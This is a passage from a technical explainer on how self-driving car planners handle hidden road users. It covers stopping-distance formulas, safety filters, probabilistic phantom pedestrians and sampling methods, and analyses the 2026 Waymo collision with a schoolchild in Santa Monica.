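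**A hidden driver speeds.** In the example with the 80-metre view, a hidden car would have to cover 80 metres in 4 seconds to reach the crossing point before the self-driving car had cleared it. That takes 72 kilometres per hour (20 metres per second) on a road with a limit of 50. The margin is fairly generous, but some drivers exceed it. The method could also fail at legal speeds if a driver ignores a stop sign, because Orzechowski and colleagues discard hidden lanes whose traffic has to give way.

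Koschi and Althoff recorded how often road users broke the limits assumed for them during four drives near Munich in March 2019. When a road user broke a limit, the software raised it for that road user.

| Limit | Assumed value | How often broken | Average raised limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle, speed | 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% | 1.43 times the speed limit |
| Motor vehicle, acceleration | 8.0 m/s² | 0.03% | 9.50 m/s² |
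| Cyclist, speed | 12.0 m/s | 0.27% | 12.92 m/s |
| Cyclist, acceleration | 3.5 m/s² | 0.59% | 4.57 m/s² |
| Pedestrian, speed | 2.0 m/s | 5.83% | 3.39 m/s |
| Pedestrian, acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 6.91% | 2.18 m/s² |

The percentages refer to 90,779 motor vehicles, 4,770 cyclists and 15,650 pedestrians. These counts presumably include the same road user many times, since a car couldn't pass that many in four drives of 17 kilometres. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations to measurement errors or missing map data, so people probably broke the limits less often than the table shows.

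The limit on assumed pedestrian speed is still a concern. Two metres per second is a brisk walk, and a child running out from behind a parked car is easily faster. Raising the limit after a violation helps only with pedestrians the sensors can see, because the system can't measure a hidden pedestrian's speed until it may be too late to brake. The assumed speed for hidden pedestrians therefore has to be high enough from the start, and 2 metres per second is too low near a school.

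**The map is wrong.** In the Munich drives, the assumption the software had to relax most often, in 31 percent of cases, was that cyclists stay in their mapped lanes. In one situation the map data had no suitable lane for a cyclist and didn't show that an oncoming vehicle had to give way. The software therefore allowed for both to cross the car's path, and the planner found no new safe path.

That error made the car too cautious. A map that omits a side road makes the car less cautious than it should be, because the software has no lane on which to place a phantom. Koschi and Althoff let designers manually add places where hidden road users may appear, such as doors from which pedestrians may step out, but this only works for places someone knows about.

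**The sensors miss something in plain view.** *Share the Unseen* explicitly assumes that space detected as free really is free. An error in that detection has worse consequences when the planner remembers it. Suppose that one second ago the lidar missed a car 50 metres away and reported the lane empty out to 80 metres. The car is now 35 metres away, hidden behind the van, and can arrive in 2.3 seconds. The planner calculates that nothing can arrive for 4.3 seconds, so it goes. A planner with no memory would have yielded, because it always allows for a car just beyond the 30 metres in view.

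Theunisse found that a robot's lidar very occasionally failed to register another vehicle at all. Detecting the vehicle in the next scan didn't correct the error, because the software had already deleted the vehicle's possible states and couldn't restore them. If the vehicle then went out of view again, the planner would treat its hiding place as empty. A speeding car can cause the same problem by entering an area the software has marked as unreachable. Theunisse suggests putting anything the lidar detects on the road back into the set of possible hidden road users, which would limit how long the error lasts.

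The Munich drives tested little of this, because the software gave the car a fixed rectangular field of view, 100 metres by 60, and ignored anything that blocked that view. Koschi and Althoff computed the planned paths after the drives, because the authorities had not yet approved letting the software drive. The drives show that the predictions run fast enough in real traffic and usually leave the car a safe path, but the evidence on blocked views comes from a simulated junction.

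### The cost of imperfect sensors

Theunisse tested the methods on a small wheeled robot with a flat-scanning lidar, in lanes half a metre wide. The software from *Foresee the Unseen* assumes perfect input, so Theunisse measured the errors in the robot's lidar, position estimate and steering and added margins for them. The margins shrink the field of view and enlarge the space the robot is predicted to occupy. Theunisse then compared planners with and without memory, and with and without these margins.

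Six traffic scenes were chosen from the 300 in the original paper to include some where memory had helped and some where it hadn't. When sensor errors were ignored, the planner with memory crossed the junction faster in all six. With the margins in place, memory gave a significant advantage in only three, where it could save 2.2 seconds. In the other three, the robot's reduced field of view had shown it too little of the lane for its memory to be useful.

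A second test measured how large a gap between two vehicles the robot needed before it would cross.

| Planner | No margins for error | With margins |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3.9 m | 6.7 m |
| With memory | 2.7 m | 4.7 m |

Memory reduced the gap by about 30 percent in both columns, but the margins increased it by more than 70 percent, so a planner with memory and margins needed more room than one with neither.

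In the hardest test, a parked vehicle beside the robot's lane blocked its view of the road it had to cross. In seven attempts at each of five layouts, the planner with memory and no margins got through all 35 times. With margins, it succeeded only in the layout where the parked vehicle was farthest from the junction. The planner without memory also succeeded only in that layout. The parked vehicle blocked the robot's view until the robot had passed it, so the robot had nothing useful to remember.

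When Theunisse removed the margins one group at a time, removing those for the lidar and the field of view helped most in the traffic and parked-vehicle tests. Better sensors would therefore remove much of the extra caution, and a full-size car with a good lidar would probably do better than this robot.

Predicting too far ahead also made the robot overcautious. With a horizon of 30 steps, about ten seconds, it couldn't cross even an empty junction. The predicted areas for vehicles that might be just beyond the sensors' range kept growing until they blocked every path.

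The margins also make the guarantee probable rather than certain. Theunisse set them at two standard deviations above the average error for the lidar, and at one for most of the errors in the robot's own position and steering. If the error model is right, a single measurement's error exceeds a two-standard-deviation margin about 2 percent of the time and a one-standard-deviation margin about 16 percent of the time. Not every such error causes a collision, and larger margins would have slowed the robot further. Theunisse leaves the choice of values to public debate.

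### Searching for the worst hidden vehicle

A reachable set shows where a hidden vehicle could be, but not which path would do the most harm. Some hidden vehicles would hit a car that kept to its plan, but the car could avoid them by braking gently. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) searches for the path that does the most harm even after the car has responded as well as it can.

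The method starts with thousands of possible hidden vehicles and pedestrians. For each one, it tries different speeds and past movements, tracing its path back through earlier frames of sensor data. It keeps only those that could have stayed hidden throughout without passing through space that the sensors showed to be empty or occupied, leaving the road, or moving in an impossible way.

The second stage looks for a legal path from one of these starting points that would collide with the car's current plan. For every such path, the software finds the car's best available response and scores it on progress and comfort, with a collision as the worst result. It then picks the hidden path that leaves the car with the lowest score:

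worst path = arg min over hidden paths of (max over the car's responses of the score)

The car's response becomes its new plan, and the search starts again. The search stops when it can't lower the score any further, finds no new collision, finds no safe response or runs out of rounds.

Tan and colleagues tested this on eight recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Extending the memory from 1 frame to 20 reduced the number of possible hidden road users by 18.45 percent on average, from about 3,735 to 3,046 per scene. The reduction ranged from 4.57 percent to 35.44 percent, depending on how much of the hidden area came into view as the car moved. These gains are modest compared with those in the simulated merge by Wang, Burger and Stiller, where the car could watch both ends of a short hidden stretch.

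In six scenes the search found a hidden vehicle that would hit the car if the car kept to its original plan. The car could avoid all six, with scores between 84.71 and 96.26 out of 100. In the other two scenes the search found no legal path that led to a collision.

These results can't certify that a plan is safe. The search tries a limited number of paths and may miss a dangerous one, whereas a reachable set includes every path that its assumptions allow. "Avoidable" may also be too optimistic, because the software chooses the car's response knowing the hidden vehicle's whole path in advance. A real car would learn of the other vehicle only when it came into view, and might have too little time for the same manoeuvre. The search is more useful for testing, since it gives engineers a specific hidden vehicle to try against their planner.

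## Choosing a speed that allows for what is hidden

After a planner has identified what could come out of a hidden stretch of road, it must still choose how fast to approach. Driving instructors have long taught that on bends and in fog, drivers should always go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. The same rule works for a computer, which can use a few lines of algebra to calculate the maximum speed.

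### Stopping within the visible distance

A car's stopping distance has two parts. During the delay t between an obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking hold, a car at speed v covers vt. It then brakes at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/2a. To stop within a visible distance d, it needs

vt + v²/2a ≤ d

Solving the quadratic for v gives the highest safe speed:

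v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

Nyberg and colleagues simulate a car driving over the crest of a hill, where only 15 metres of the road ahead are visible. The car brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. It can therefore stop for a stationary car just out of sight only if its speed is at most √(1 + 150) − 1, or about 11.3 metres per second (41 kilometres per hour). The simulation starts at 14 metres per second. At that speed, the car would travel 2.8 metres during the delay and 19.6 metres while braking, or 22.4 metres in total. If a stationary car came into view 15 metres ahead, the moving car would hit it at 8.6 metres per second.

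Doubling the view to 30 metres raises the safe speed only to 16.3 metres per second, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the safe speed for a 15-metre view falls to 8.9 metres per second. With good brakes but a delay of a full second, which is nearer to a human driver's, it falls to 8.2 metres per second. A computer's quicker reactions therefore raise the safe speed at this crest by about 3 metres per second. The designer can either keep that gain as a safety margin or use it to let the car drive faster.

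For traffic going the same way, a stationary vehicle is the worst case. A hidden car moving at 10 metres per second would travel another 6 metres even if it braked at 8 metres per second squared, the hardest braking the simulation allows other vehicles. An oncoming car on a single-track road would be worse, because each driver would have only half the distance between them to stop in. If they came into view of each other 15 metres apart, the safe speed would drop to 7.7 metres per second.

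### Safety filters

An engineer could build the stopping rule into the planner, or add it after the planner as a safety filter that replaces any plan that breaks the rule with a fallback, such as braking to a stop. Some filters use reachable sets to check the plan against everything other road users could do. Others use simpler formulas for safe distances, such as those in the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model.

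Engineers like filters because the safety argument then depends only on the filter and the fallback, so the main planner can be almost anything, including a neural network that nobody fully understands. But the filter has to account for hidden road users, as the *OcclusionCBF* comparison showed.

Even a filter that allows for what is hidden steps in only when a plan is about to become unsafe. In the crest simulation, the car can see 50 metres ahead at first, to the top of the hill, and loses a metre of view for every metre it drives. At its target speed of 15 metres per second, it needs 25.5 metres to stop. For about the first 24 metres, every plan to continue at that speed passes the check. After that, the car has no stopping distance to spare, and the filter has to brake as hard as it can.

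### A planner that keeps a stop in reserve

Nyberg and colleagues put the same check inside the planner, so that it can see the trouble coming. (Earlier planners that anticipated their own safety filters dealt only with visible road users, and the computation grew quickly as more of them were added.) Their planner starts afresh every 0.2 seconds and looks five seconds ahead, in five stages:

1. It generates 128 possible speed curves from the car's current state. Half of them end at speeds spread evenly between zero and 15 metres per second. The other half reach the target speed, some quickly and some slowly.
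2. It discards any curve that would hit the traffic it expects. For this test it assumes that visible vehicles hold their speed and that nothing comes out of the hidden area.
3. It drops that assumption and checks whether, at the end of the curve, the car could still brake to a standstill without hitting anything that any road user, visible or hidden, could do by then. It discards the curve if no such stop exists.
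4. It sorts the remaining curves into 32 bands by speed and keeps only the cheapest in each band.
5. It extends each of these with 128 new curves and repeats the tests, until the plans cover all five stages.
6. It chooses the plan with the lowest total cost. If no plan is left, the car brakes, using the stop that the previous round had already checked.

The cost at each moment is

j² + (v − 15)²

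where j is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A jolt therefore costs something, and so does driving slower than the target speed.

The pruning in step 4 makes the search feasible. Five stages with 128 choices each would give about 34 billion plans, whereas keeping 32 at each stage limits the total to about 16,500 curves, but the planner may discard the start of the best plan. Nyberg and colleagues accept this because they consider the right balance of safety, comfort and speed subjective.

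The planner slows the car early because of step 3. It uses a map of the road's shape to work out how much the car will see from each future position. A plan that arrives near the crest at 15 metres per second has no safe stop there, so the planner discards it while the car is still well short of the hill. Of the plans that arrive slowly enough, the planner gives the best score to one that slows the car gently.

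The planner also avoids the opposite mistake of driving as though a car were certain to appear. It chooses a plan suited to the likely case, in which nothing comes out, and requires only that the car be able to stop if something does. The requirement is stricter for the first stage, which the car is about to drive. Both that stretch and the stop after it must be safe from any move other road users could make. Later stages don't have to meet this stricter requirement because the car will check the road again before reaching them.

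The safety argument works by induction. Suppose the car starts in a state from which it can stop safely. In each round it either adopts a new plan that includes a safe stop or carries out the stop it already had. So the car always has a safe stop available, provided the reachable sets leave nothing out and the brakes perform as assumed.

### Three planners at the same crest

Nyberg and colleagues ran each of three versions of the planner twice at the crest, once with an empty road beyond it and once with a stationary car hidden there.

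The version that made no allowance for hidden traffic stayed close to 15 metres per second and could not stop in time when the car came into view. By the formula above, it would still have been moving at about 10 metres per second after 15 metres.

The version with a safety filter drove normally for two seconds and then made an emergency stop, whether or not another car was there. It stopped just in time if there was one, and otherwise accelerated hard until the filter restricted it again. Passengers would find this unpleasant, and a driver following would see the car brake violently with an empty road ahead.

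The occlusion-aware version slowed down before the crest, so the filter never had to intervene. Both this version and the filter version avoided hitting the hidden car, but planning ahead made the drive smoother and easier for other people to predict. This is useful because an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. However, the result does not show that the new planner prevents more collisions with hidden cars.

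The same approach can supply training examples for driving models that learn by imitation. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a rule-based driver to produce pairs of scenes. In one scene of each pair, a pedestrian comes out of a hidden area, and in the other, nobody does. The driver slows to the same speed on the approach and drives identically in both scenes until the pedestrian appears. If nobody appears, it holds that speed until it has passed the hidden area, then accelerates. Examples in which the driver slowed down only when there was a pedestrian would be useless, because a real car cannot tell the two scenes apart in advance.

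The crest is an easy scene. The simulated car can't steer, nothing crosses its path, no traffic comes towards it, and the map gives the exact shape of the hill. Most importantly, the car detects any vehicle the moment it is in range, and the stopping rule leaves no margin for slower detection. A car that approaches at 11.3 metres per second and recognises the obstacle 0.3 seconds late hits it at 5.8 metres per second. Nyberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the assumed field of view to cover such errors, but they did not test this.

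### Someone stepping out from the side

Parked cars are harder to plan for than a crest, because a pedestrian can step out from between them at any distance ahead, even two metres. The car can't always stop in time, so choosing a safe speed requires a slightly different calculation.

Say that a child comes into view at a sideways distance g from the car's path and runs towards it at speed u. The child reaches the path after g/u seconds. If the crossing point is farther ahead than the car's stopping distance, the car can stop. If it is so close that the car covers the distance in less than g/u seconds, the front of the car has gone past before the child gets there. The danger lies in between, and there is no "in between" if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car covers in g/u seconds:

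vt + v²/2a ≤ v · g/u, which gives v ≤ 2a(g/u − t)

If a child runs at 3 metres per second, the delay is 0.2 seconds, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared (a reasonable figure for an emergency stop on dry asphalt), the highest safe speed with a sideways gap of 1 metre is 1.9 metres per second, or about 4 miles per hour. With a gap of 2 metres, it is 6.5 metres per second, or about 15 miles per hour. Moving over is therefore very effective where the street is wide enough. The formula gives speeds that are a little too high, because it ignores a child who runs into the side of the car and assumes that the car correctly decides whether to brake or keep going.

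Drivers do not slow to walking pace past every parked car, and city traffic would hardly move if they did. Above the safe speed, each space between parked cars has a window of time in which a child who steps out cannot be saved by braking. The window lasts t + v/2a − g/u seconds, where t is the reaction time, v is the car's speed, a is its braking deceleration, g is the sideways gap between the car and the parked cars, and u is the child's speed. With a 1-metre gap, it lasts 0.41 seconds at 17 miles per hour and 0.19 seconds at 10. Slowing from 17 to 10 roughly halves the chance of hitting a child who steps out at a random moment, and makes the remaining collisions less severe. Whether that is worth the delay depends on how likely a child is to be there.

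### The collision in Santa Monica

The central question in the Waymo collision of January 23, 2026 is whether the car's speed allowed for what was hidden from it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, published preliminary facts on March 3. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board.

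Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the same junction. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth, walked to its front, and crossed quickly behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead, which stood between her and the approaching Waymo. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

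The speed limit at that point in the school zone was 25 miles per hour, but the collision happened about 40 feet past the end of a zone with a limit of 15. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB doesn't give the car's speed inside the 15 zone. Moderate acceleration after the boundary could account for the extra 2 miles per hour, so the 17 miles per hour figure doesn't show that the car had been speeding.

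According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation on January 28, the SUV was double-parked, with several other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB's later account draws on video from the car and from a school security camera, so it is probably the better guide to where the vehicles stood. The difference is not very important, because a child is, if anything, more likely to step out from a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time than from behind a single parked SUV.

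Police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. School zones exist largely because children cross in the wrong place, so where she crossed has little bearing on how fast a car should pass the queue, though it may affect legal fault.

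### How much caution was due

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo defends the car by its quick reaction, reporting that it braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it touched the girl. According to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. The difference is large, since a car at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14. The modelled driver also seems to react quickly. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, Waymo's figures imply that the driver starts braking only 0.3 seconds after the car.

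Outsiders can't properly check the comparison because, as The Robot Report points out, Waymo had not released a video. Even if the figure of 14 is exactly right, the comparison starts with both drivers already going 17 miles per hour. NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", which is largely a question about what the car did before the girl came into view.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that a robotaxi should be compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks beforehand. Waymo's model measures only what happens once the conflict is visible. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He thinks a careful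 driver would have slowed down amid the drop-off traffic or taken another route.

Stopping distances show how much the starting speed matters. The figures below assume a dry road and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Stopping distance, 0.2 s delay | Stopping distance, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 2.3 m | 5.9 m |
| 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 4.6 m | 9.9 m |
| 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 5.6 m | 11.7 m |
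| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 11.2 m | 20.1 m |

At 10 miles per hour the car needs less than half the distance to stop that it needs at 17. A human with a one-second delay who drives at 10 needs about the same distance as the computer at 17, so driving slower makes up for almost all of the human's slower reaction.

Waymo's numbers allow a sharper estimate that doesn't depend on the assumed braking rate. Constant braking takes the same amount off the *square* of the speed in every metre. Going from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes off 289 − 36 = 253, which is the square of 15.9. With the same delay and brakes, a car going 15.9 miles per hour or less when the girl came into view at the same distance would have stopped before it reached her. So 15 miles per hour, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, would have been slow enough.

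Assuming braking at 7 metres per second squared and a 0.2-second delay for the car, the girl came into view about 5.1 metres ahead, and the human driver in Waymo's model would start braking after half a second. At 12 miles per hour, 5 slower than the Waymo, that driver would have stopped in 4.7 metres and avoided the collision despite reacting more slowly than the car. This supports Koopman's point fairly directly, though the estimate relies on Waymo's rounded figures and assumes steady braking.

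These estimates rely on hindsight, since nobody could have known that the girl would appear about 5 metres ahead. Had she appeared at 3 metres, a car at 15 miles per hour would have hit her too, though one at 10 would still have stopped. The Waymo was already well below the posted limit. At 25 miles per hour, with the same reactions, it would have struck her at about 20. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies self-driving cars, made the same point in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He added that Waymo's cars keep to the limit in school zones, while many human drivers don't.

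The low speed doesn't prove caution either. Waymo's car had recently turned at a junction, and the girl crossed behind the fourth car in the queue, perhaps 25 metres from the stop sign. A car accelerating gently from a standstill, at 1.2 metres per second squared, reaches 17 miles per hour in about that distance. Waymo's car may have been going slowly because of the school, or it may have still been picking up speed. Waymo could determine which from its logs.

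Passing a 30-metre queue takes 3.9 seconds at 17 miles per hour and 6.7 seconds at 10, so the slower speed would have added about three seconds. The car had no passenger to delay, and it had just stopped in front of the school, so the school's location was already known. Three seconds matters little next to the risk of hitting a child at drop-off time, and on the published facts 17 miles per hour looks too fast for that spot by the standard of a careful driver. The Waymo still did well compared with ordinary drivers, many of whom would have passed the same queue faster and braked later.

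Unlike the Cruise car in San Francisco, this car stopped almost at once after the impact and stayed in its lane until a remote worker in Michigan, who had called the emergency services, gave it directions to pull over. NHTSA is also examining this part of its behaviour.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary facts, and neither it nor NHTSA appears to have reached a conclusion about the collision since. NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, but that concerns school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact, the car's planned paths, and its predictions of what other road users would do. Investigators could use these to tell whether the planner had allowed for anyone stepping out of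 the queue.

The regulator also asked how the company maps school zones and sets speeds in them, and how its cars recognise children and groups of children. A crossing guard or a group of children on the pavement makes it more likely that a child is between two queued vehicles. A stopping-distance formula doesn't account for this, because the guard or group doesn't change what the car can see in that gap.

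## Weighing hidden hazards by their probability

Worst-case planning treats a gap between parked vans on an empty industrial road the same as a gap outside a school. It depends only on whether someone could be hidden there, and someone nearly always could. Where the view is badly blocked, the car's only safe option may be to stay where it is.

*Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* shows how often a worst-case planner can freeze, meaning that it stops for good because of what might be hidden ahead. The study ran three planners through five simulated scenes, 500 times each, with a hidden road user in every scene. The worst-case planner, which used Koschi and Althoff's predictions, never hit anyone, but it froze in 70 percent of runs at one junction and in 97.8 percent of runs in the scene with a hidden pedestrian. A planner that ignored hidden traffic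 never froze, but it collided in 15.8 percent of runs at the junction and 24 percent in the pedestrian scene. The study's own method, which lowers the car's speed limit as the estimated risk rises, also never froze, and it collided in 6 and 10 percent of runs in the same two scenes.

The method avoids freezing partly because its speed limit never drops to zero, so the car creeps forward however high the risk is. The paper also reports that the method's collision rate is only 0.4 percentage points higher than the worst-case planner's, but that figure matches just one mild scene out of the five.

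The 10 percent chance of a collision applies only when someone steps out. If that happens on one passage in 1,000, the same driving causes a collision on one passage in 10,000. Outside a school, where people step out more often, hitting one pedestrian in ten would be terrible. A planner therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how likely a hidden person is, so that it can pass the industrial road fairly quickly and slow right down at the school.

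### When nobody appears

Suppose a planner starts with a 10 percent belief that a pedestrian is standing behind a truck. If one is there, the chance that they would have stepped out by now is 50 percent. The car has seen no one. By Bayes' rule, the belief becomes

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5.3 percent

The evidence comes from the visible road beside the hidden space, and a pedestrian would have had an even chance of appearing on that road.

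After a second interval like the first, the belief falls to 2.7 percent. If new people can arrive, it eventually levels off instead of approaching zero. With a 2 percent chance of an arrival during each interval, it levels off at about 4 percent.

The 50 percent figure is an assumption about how people behave, and it can easily be wrong. If half of the people behind parked trucks are unloading them and will stay there for the next quarter of an hour, watching for that long can't lower the estimated chance that someone is there below 5.3 percent. A planner that assumed everyone would soon walk out would put the chance near zero after the same wait.

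*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows an error of this kind in a simulation. The car's software keeps a set of guesses, each with a pedestrian at a particular place or with none. The guesses with a pedestrian predict that the pedestrian will walk into view, so they lose weight when nobody appears. In one run, the estimated probability of a pedestrian fell to zero while the view was still blocked. The car accelerated and hit the pedestrian who came out after about 4.2 seconds.

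The remedy keeps moving each imagined pedestrian back to its starting place until the car can see that place. The belief then stays at its initial value, so the software also loses the legitimate drop from 10 to 5.3 percent. That is reasonable here, because the simulated pedestrians start moving only when the car comes within a certain distance, so not seeing one before then is only weak evidence that none is there.

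If the car has instead watched somebody disappear behind the truck, it should put the probability that someone is there close to 100 percent. Some driving models that learn from data still lose track of the person. In an example from *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026), an existing model called SparseDrive stops tracking a road user as soon as another vehicle hides it, then plans a path across the route the hidden road user goes on to take. BeyondSight keeps tracking the hidden road user and leaves more room.

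### Phantoms with probabilities

A POMDP planner can use such beliefs directly, by imagining many possible futures and choosing the action that does best on average. Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues, in *Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner*, describe one from the car-parts maker ZF and the Technical University of Munich. It plans afresh twice a second:

1. It finds the crosswalks, bus stops and junctions on the car's route from a map, and works out which areas near them the sensors can't see.
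2. It places a phantom vehicle or pedestrian at each edge of the view.
3. It gives each phantom a probability of coming out.
4. It simulates possible futures up to ten seconds ahead, drawing at random whether each phantom comes out, and tries accelerating, holding speed or braking at each step.
5. It carries out the first action of the plan with the best average score.

The probability in step 3 is

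P = K(D − d)/D + u/L

with a maximum of 1. K is a starting probability for the type of place, d is the phantom's distance from that place, and D is the distance beyond which the place no longer matters. The second term covers phantoms that come into view because the car has moved: u is the extra length of lane or footpath that the car can now see, and L is the length expected to contain one road user. For example, take K = 0.2 for a crosswalk and D = 20 metres. A phantom 5 metres from the crosswalk gets 0.15 from the first term. If the view grows by 2 metres and L is 40 metres, the second term adds 0.05, for a total of 20 percent. On a stretch of road far from any crosswalk, only the 5 percent remains.

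Zhang and colleagues compared this planner with a worst-case version in which the phantoms always come out at full speed. The worst-case version stopped and never started again, both at a crosswalk behind a parked vehicle and when leaving a bus stop. The probabilistic version crept forward, yielded to the pedestrians who appeared, and drove on. These were demonstrations in the team's own simulator with scripted road users, so they show that the planner can get through such situations, but not how often it would hit someone.

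The planner's penalty is 100,000 points for a collision with a real road user, 10,000 for a collision with a phantom, and 200 per step for driving 1 metre per second below the desired speed. Avoiding one step of that slowdown therefore offsets a 2 percent chance of hitting a phantom, but only a 0.2 percent chance of hitting a visible road user. The probability of appearing already accounts for doubt about whether the phantom exists, so the lower penalty discounts the hidden person a second time. The lower penalty is partly justified because each phantom is infinitely long and so gets in the way more than a real pedestrian would. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by running simulations until the driving looked suitable, and they hope to automate the search.

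### Rare hazards in a sampled future

Random draws include a hidden hazard often enough when its probability is 5 or 20 percent. The realistic probability of a hazard behind an ordinary parked truck is much smaller, so sampling will include one too rarely to be reliable.

In the earlier example, there is a 0.001 chance of a hazard that would cause a loss of 10,000, and waiting causes a loss of 1. The true expected loss from going is 10. A planner that samples 500 futures has a 61 percent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of drawing none with the hazard in it, in which case it estimates the loss as zero and goes. The estimate is 20 if the hazard turns up once and 40 if it turns up twice, so it never equals the true value of 10. Because the planner draws new samples every cycle, it mostly ignores the hazard and occasionally overreacts to it.

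Nyberg and colleagues say that one reason not to rely on such planners is that they handle rare events poorly. They add that the planners struggle to produce smooth driving, which the flickering estimate could partly explain. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes the same difficulty with rare disasters in Monte Carlo tree search, a widely used family of sampling methods.

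A standard remedy is *importance sampling*, which draws dangerous futures more often than they would happen and then reduces their weight to compensate. In the example, the planner could put the hazard in half of its 500 futures and multiply each of those losses by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate becomes 250 × 0.002 × 10,000 / 500 = 10, and chance rarely moves it by more than 1. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) added this method to an existing POMDP planner, with human experts deciding what to draw more often.

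*LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) replaces the experts with a neural network. The network learns, in a game against the planner, to find the behaviour of other road users that leaves the planner worst off. In simulated traffic modelled on three real places, including the Magic Roundabout in Swindon, this improved both safety and efficiency. However, the method deals with the routes that visible road users might take. To cover hidden ones, somebody would first have to supply a set of phantom road users for it to choose from.

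Chen and colleagues sample unusual pedestrian behaviour more often and do not reduce its weight afterwards. In a chosen share of the planner's simulated futures, the pedestrian suddenly surges forward, freezes or turns back. Raising that share from zero to 80 percent cut collisions from 9.5 to 2.3 percent of runs and lengthened the average passage from 8.0 to 9.1 seconds. The car becomes more cautious than its stated belief justifies. A designer may want this, but the probabilities the planner uses then no longer match that belief.

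### Limiting the long-term risk

A planner can also do most of the probability calculations before the drive. Wang and colleagues do this for the car and the parked truck described at the start, using a "probabilistic safety certificate", a form of the probability limit with a risk tolerance ε.

They write Ψ for the probability that the car will avoid a collision over the coming period (10 seconds in their tests), given only what it can observe. To estimate Ψ, they start the simulated car at a given position and speed and let it drive normally, with emergency braking if a pedestrian comes into view. They repeat this many times with random pedestrians. If 92 percent of the runs end without a collision, Ψ is 0.92 for that position and speed. They repeat the estimate at intervals of 2 metres in position and 0.5 metres per second in speed, and store the results in a table.

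On the road, the controller looks up Ψ and limits the car's acceleration u so that

(∂Ψ/∂v)u + (∂Ψ/∂p)v ≥ −η(Ψ − (1 − ε))

where p is the car's position, v is its speed and η is a number between 0 and 1. The left side is the rate at which Ψ is changing. If Ψ is below 1 − ε, the right side is positive, so Ψ has to rise. If Ψ is above 1 − ε, it may fall, but only slowly. Among the accelerations that meet the condition, the controller picks the one closest to what it would have done anyway.

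Suppose ε is 0.05, η is 0.2 and Ψ has dropped to 0.92. The right side is then 0.006, so the probability of safety must rise by at least 0.6 percentage points per second. Say the car is going 6 metres per second, each extra metre per second of speed lowers Ψ by 0.02, and each metre driven towards the truck lowers it by 0.004. The condition becomes −0.02u − 0.024 ≥ 0.006, so the car must brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or more. Checking the condition takes very little computation because it is linear in u.

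Wang and colleagues prove that a car keeps its overall probability of safety at 1 − ε or higher if Ψ starts at or above that level and the car meets the condition at every step. Their published algorithm is slightly weaker than the theorem because it applies the condition only when Ψ is 1 − ε or lower. With the same numbers and Ψ at 0.97, the theorem's condition already requires braking at 1 metre per second squared, but the algorithm does not change the speed. The probability can therefore fall below the limit before the controller brings it back.

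### Fifty trials at one crossing

Wang and colleagues tested six controllers at this one crossing from five starting points and ran 50 trials of each combination. "Planned stop" always halts at the crossing before driving on. "Reachable sets" is Firoozi and colleagues' method, which plans for the worst-case hidden pedestrian. TransFuser is a neural network that learned to drive by imitating an expert.

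| Controller | 180 m, 5 m/s | 180 m, 2 m/s | 120 m, 6 m/s | 120 m, 3 m/s | 60 m, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificate | 100%, 25.4 s | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 21.1 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Worst-case braking | 100%, 47.0 s | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 100%, 32.1 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Planned stop | 94%, 33.0 s | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 96%, 27.9 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| Reachable sets | 86%, 41.6 s | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 94%, 31.4 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
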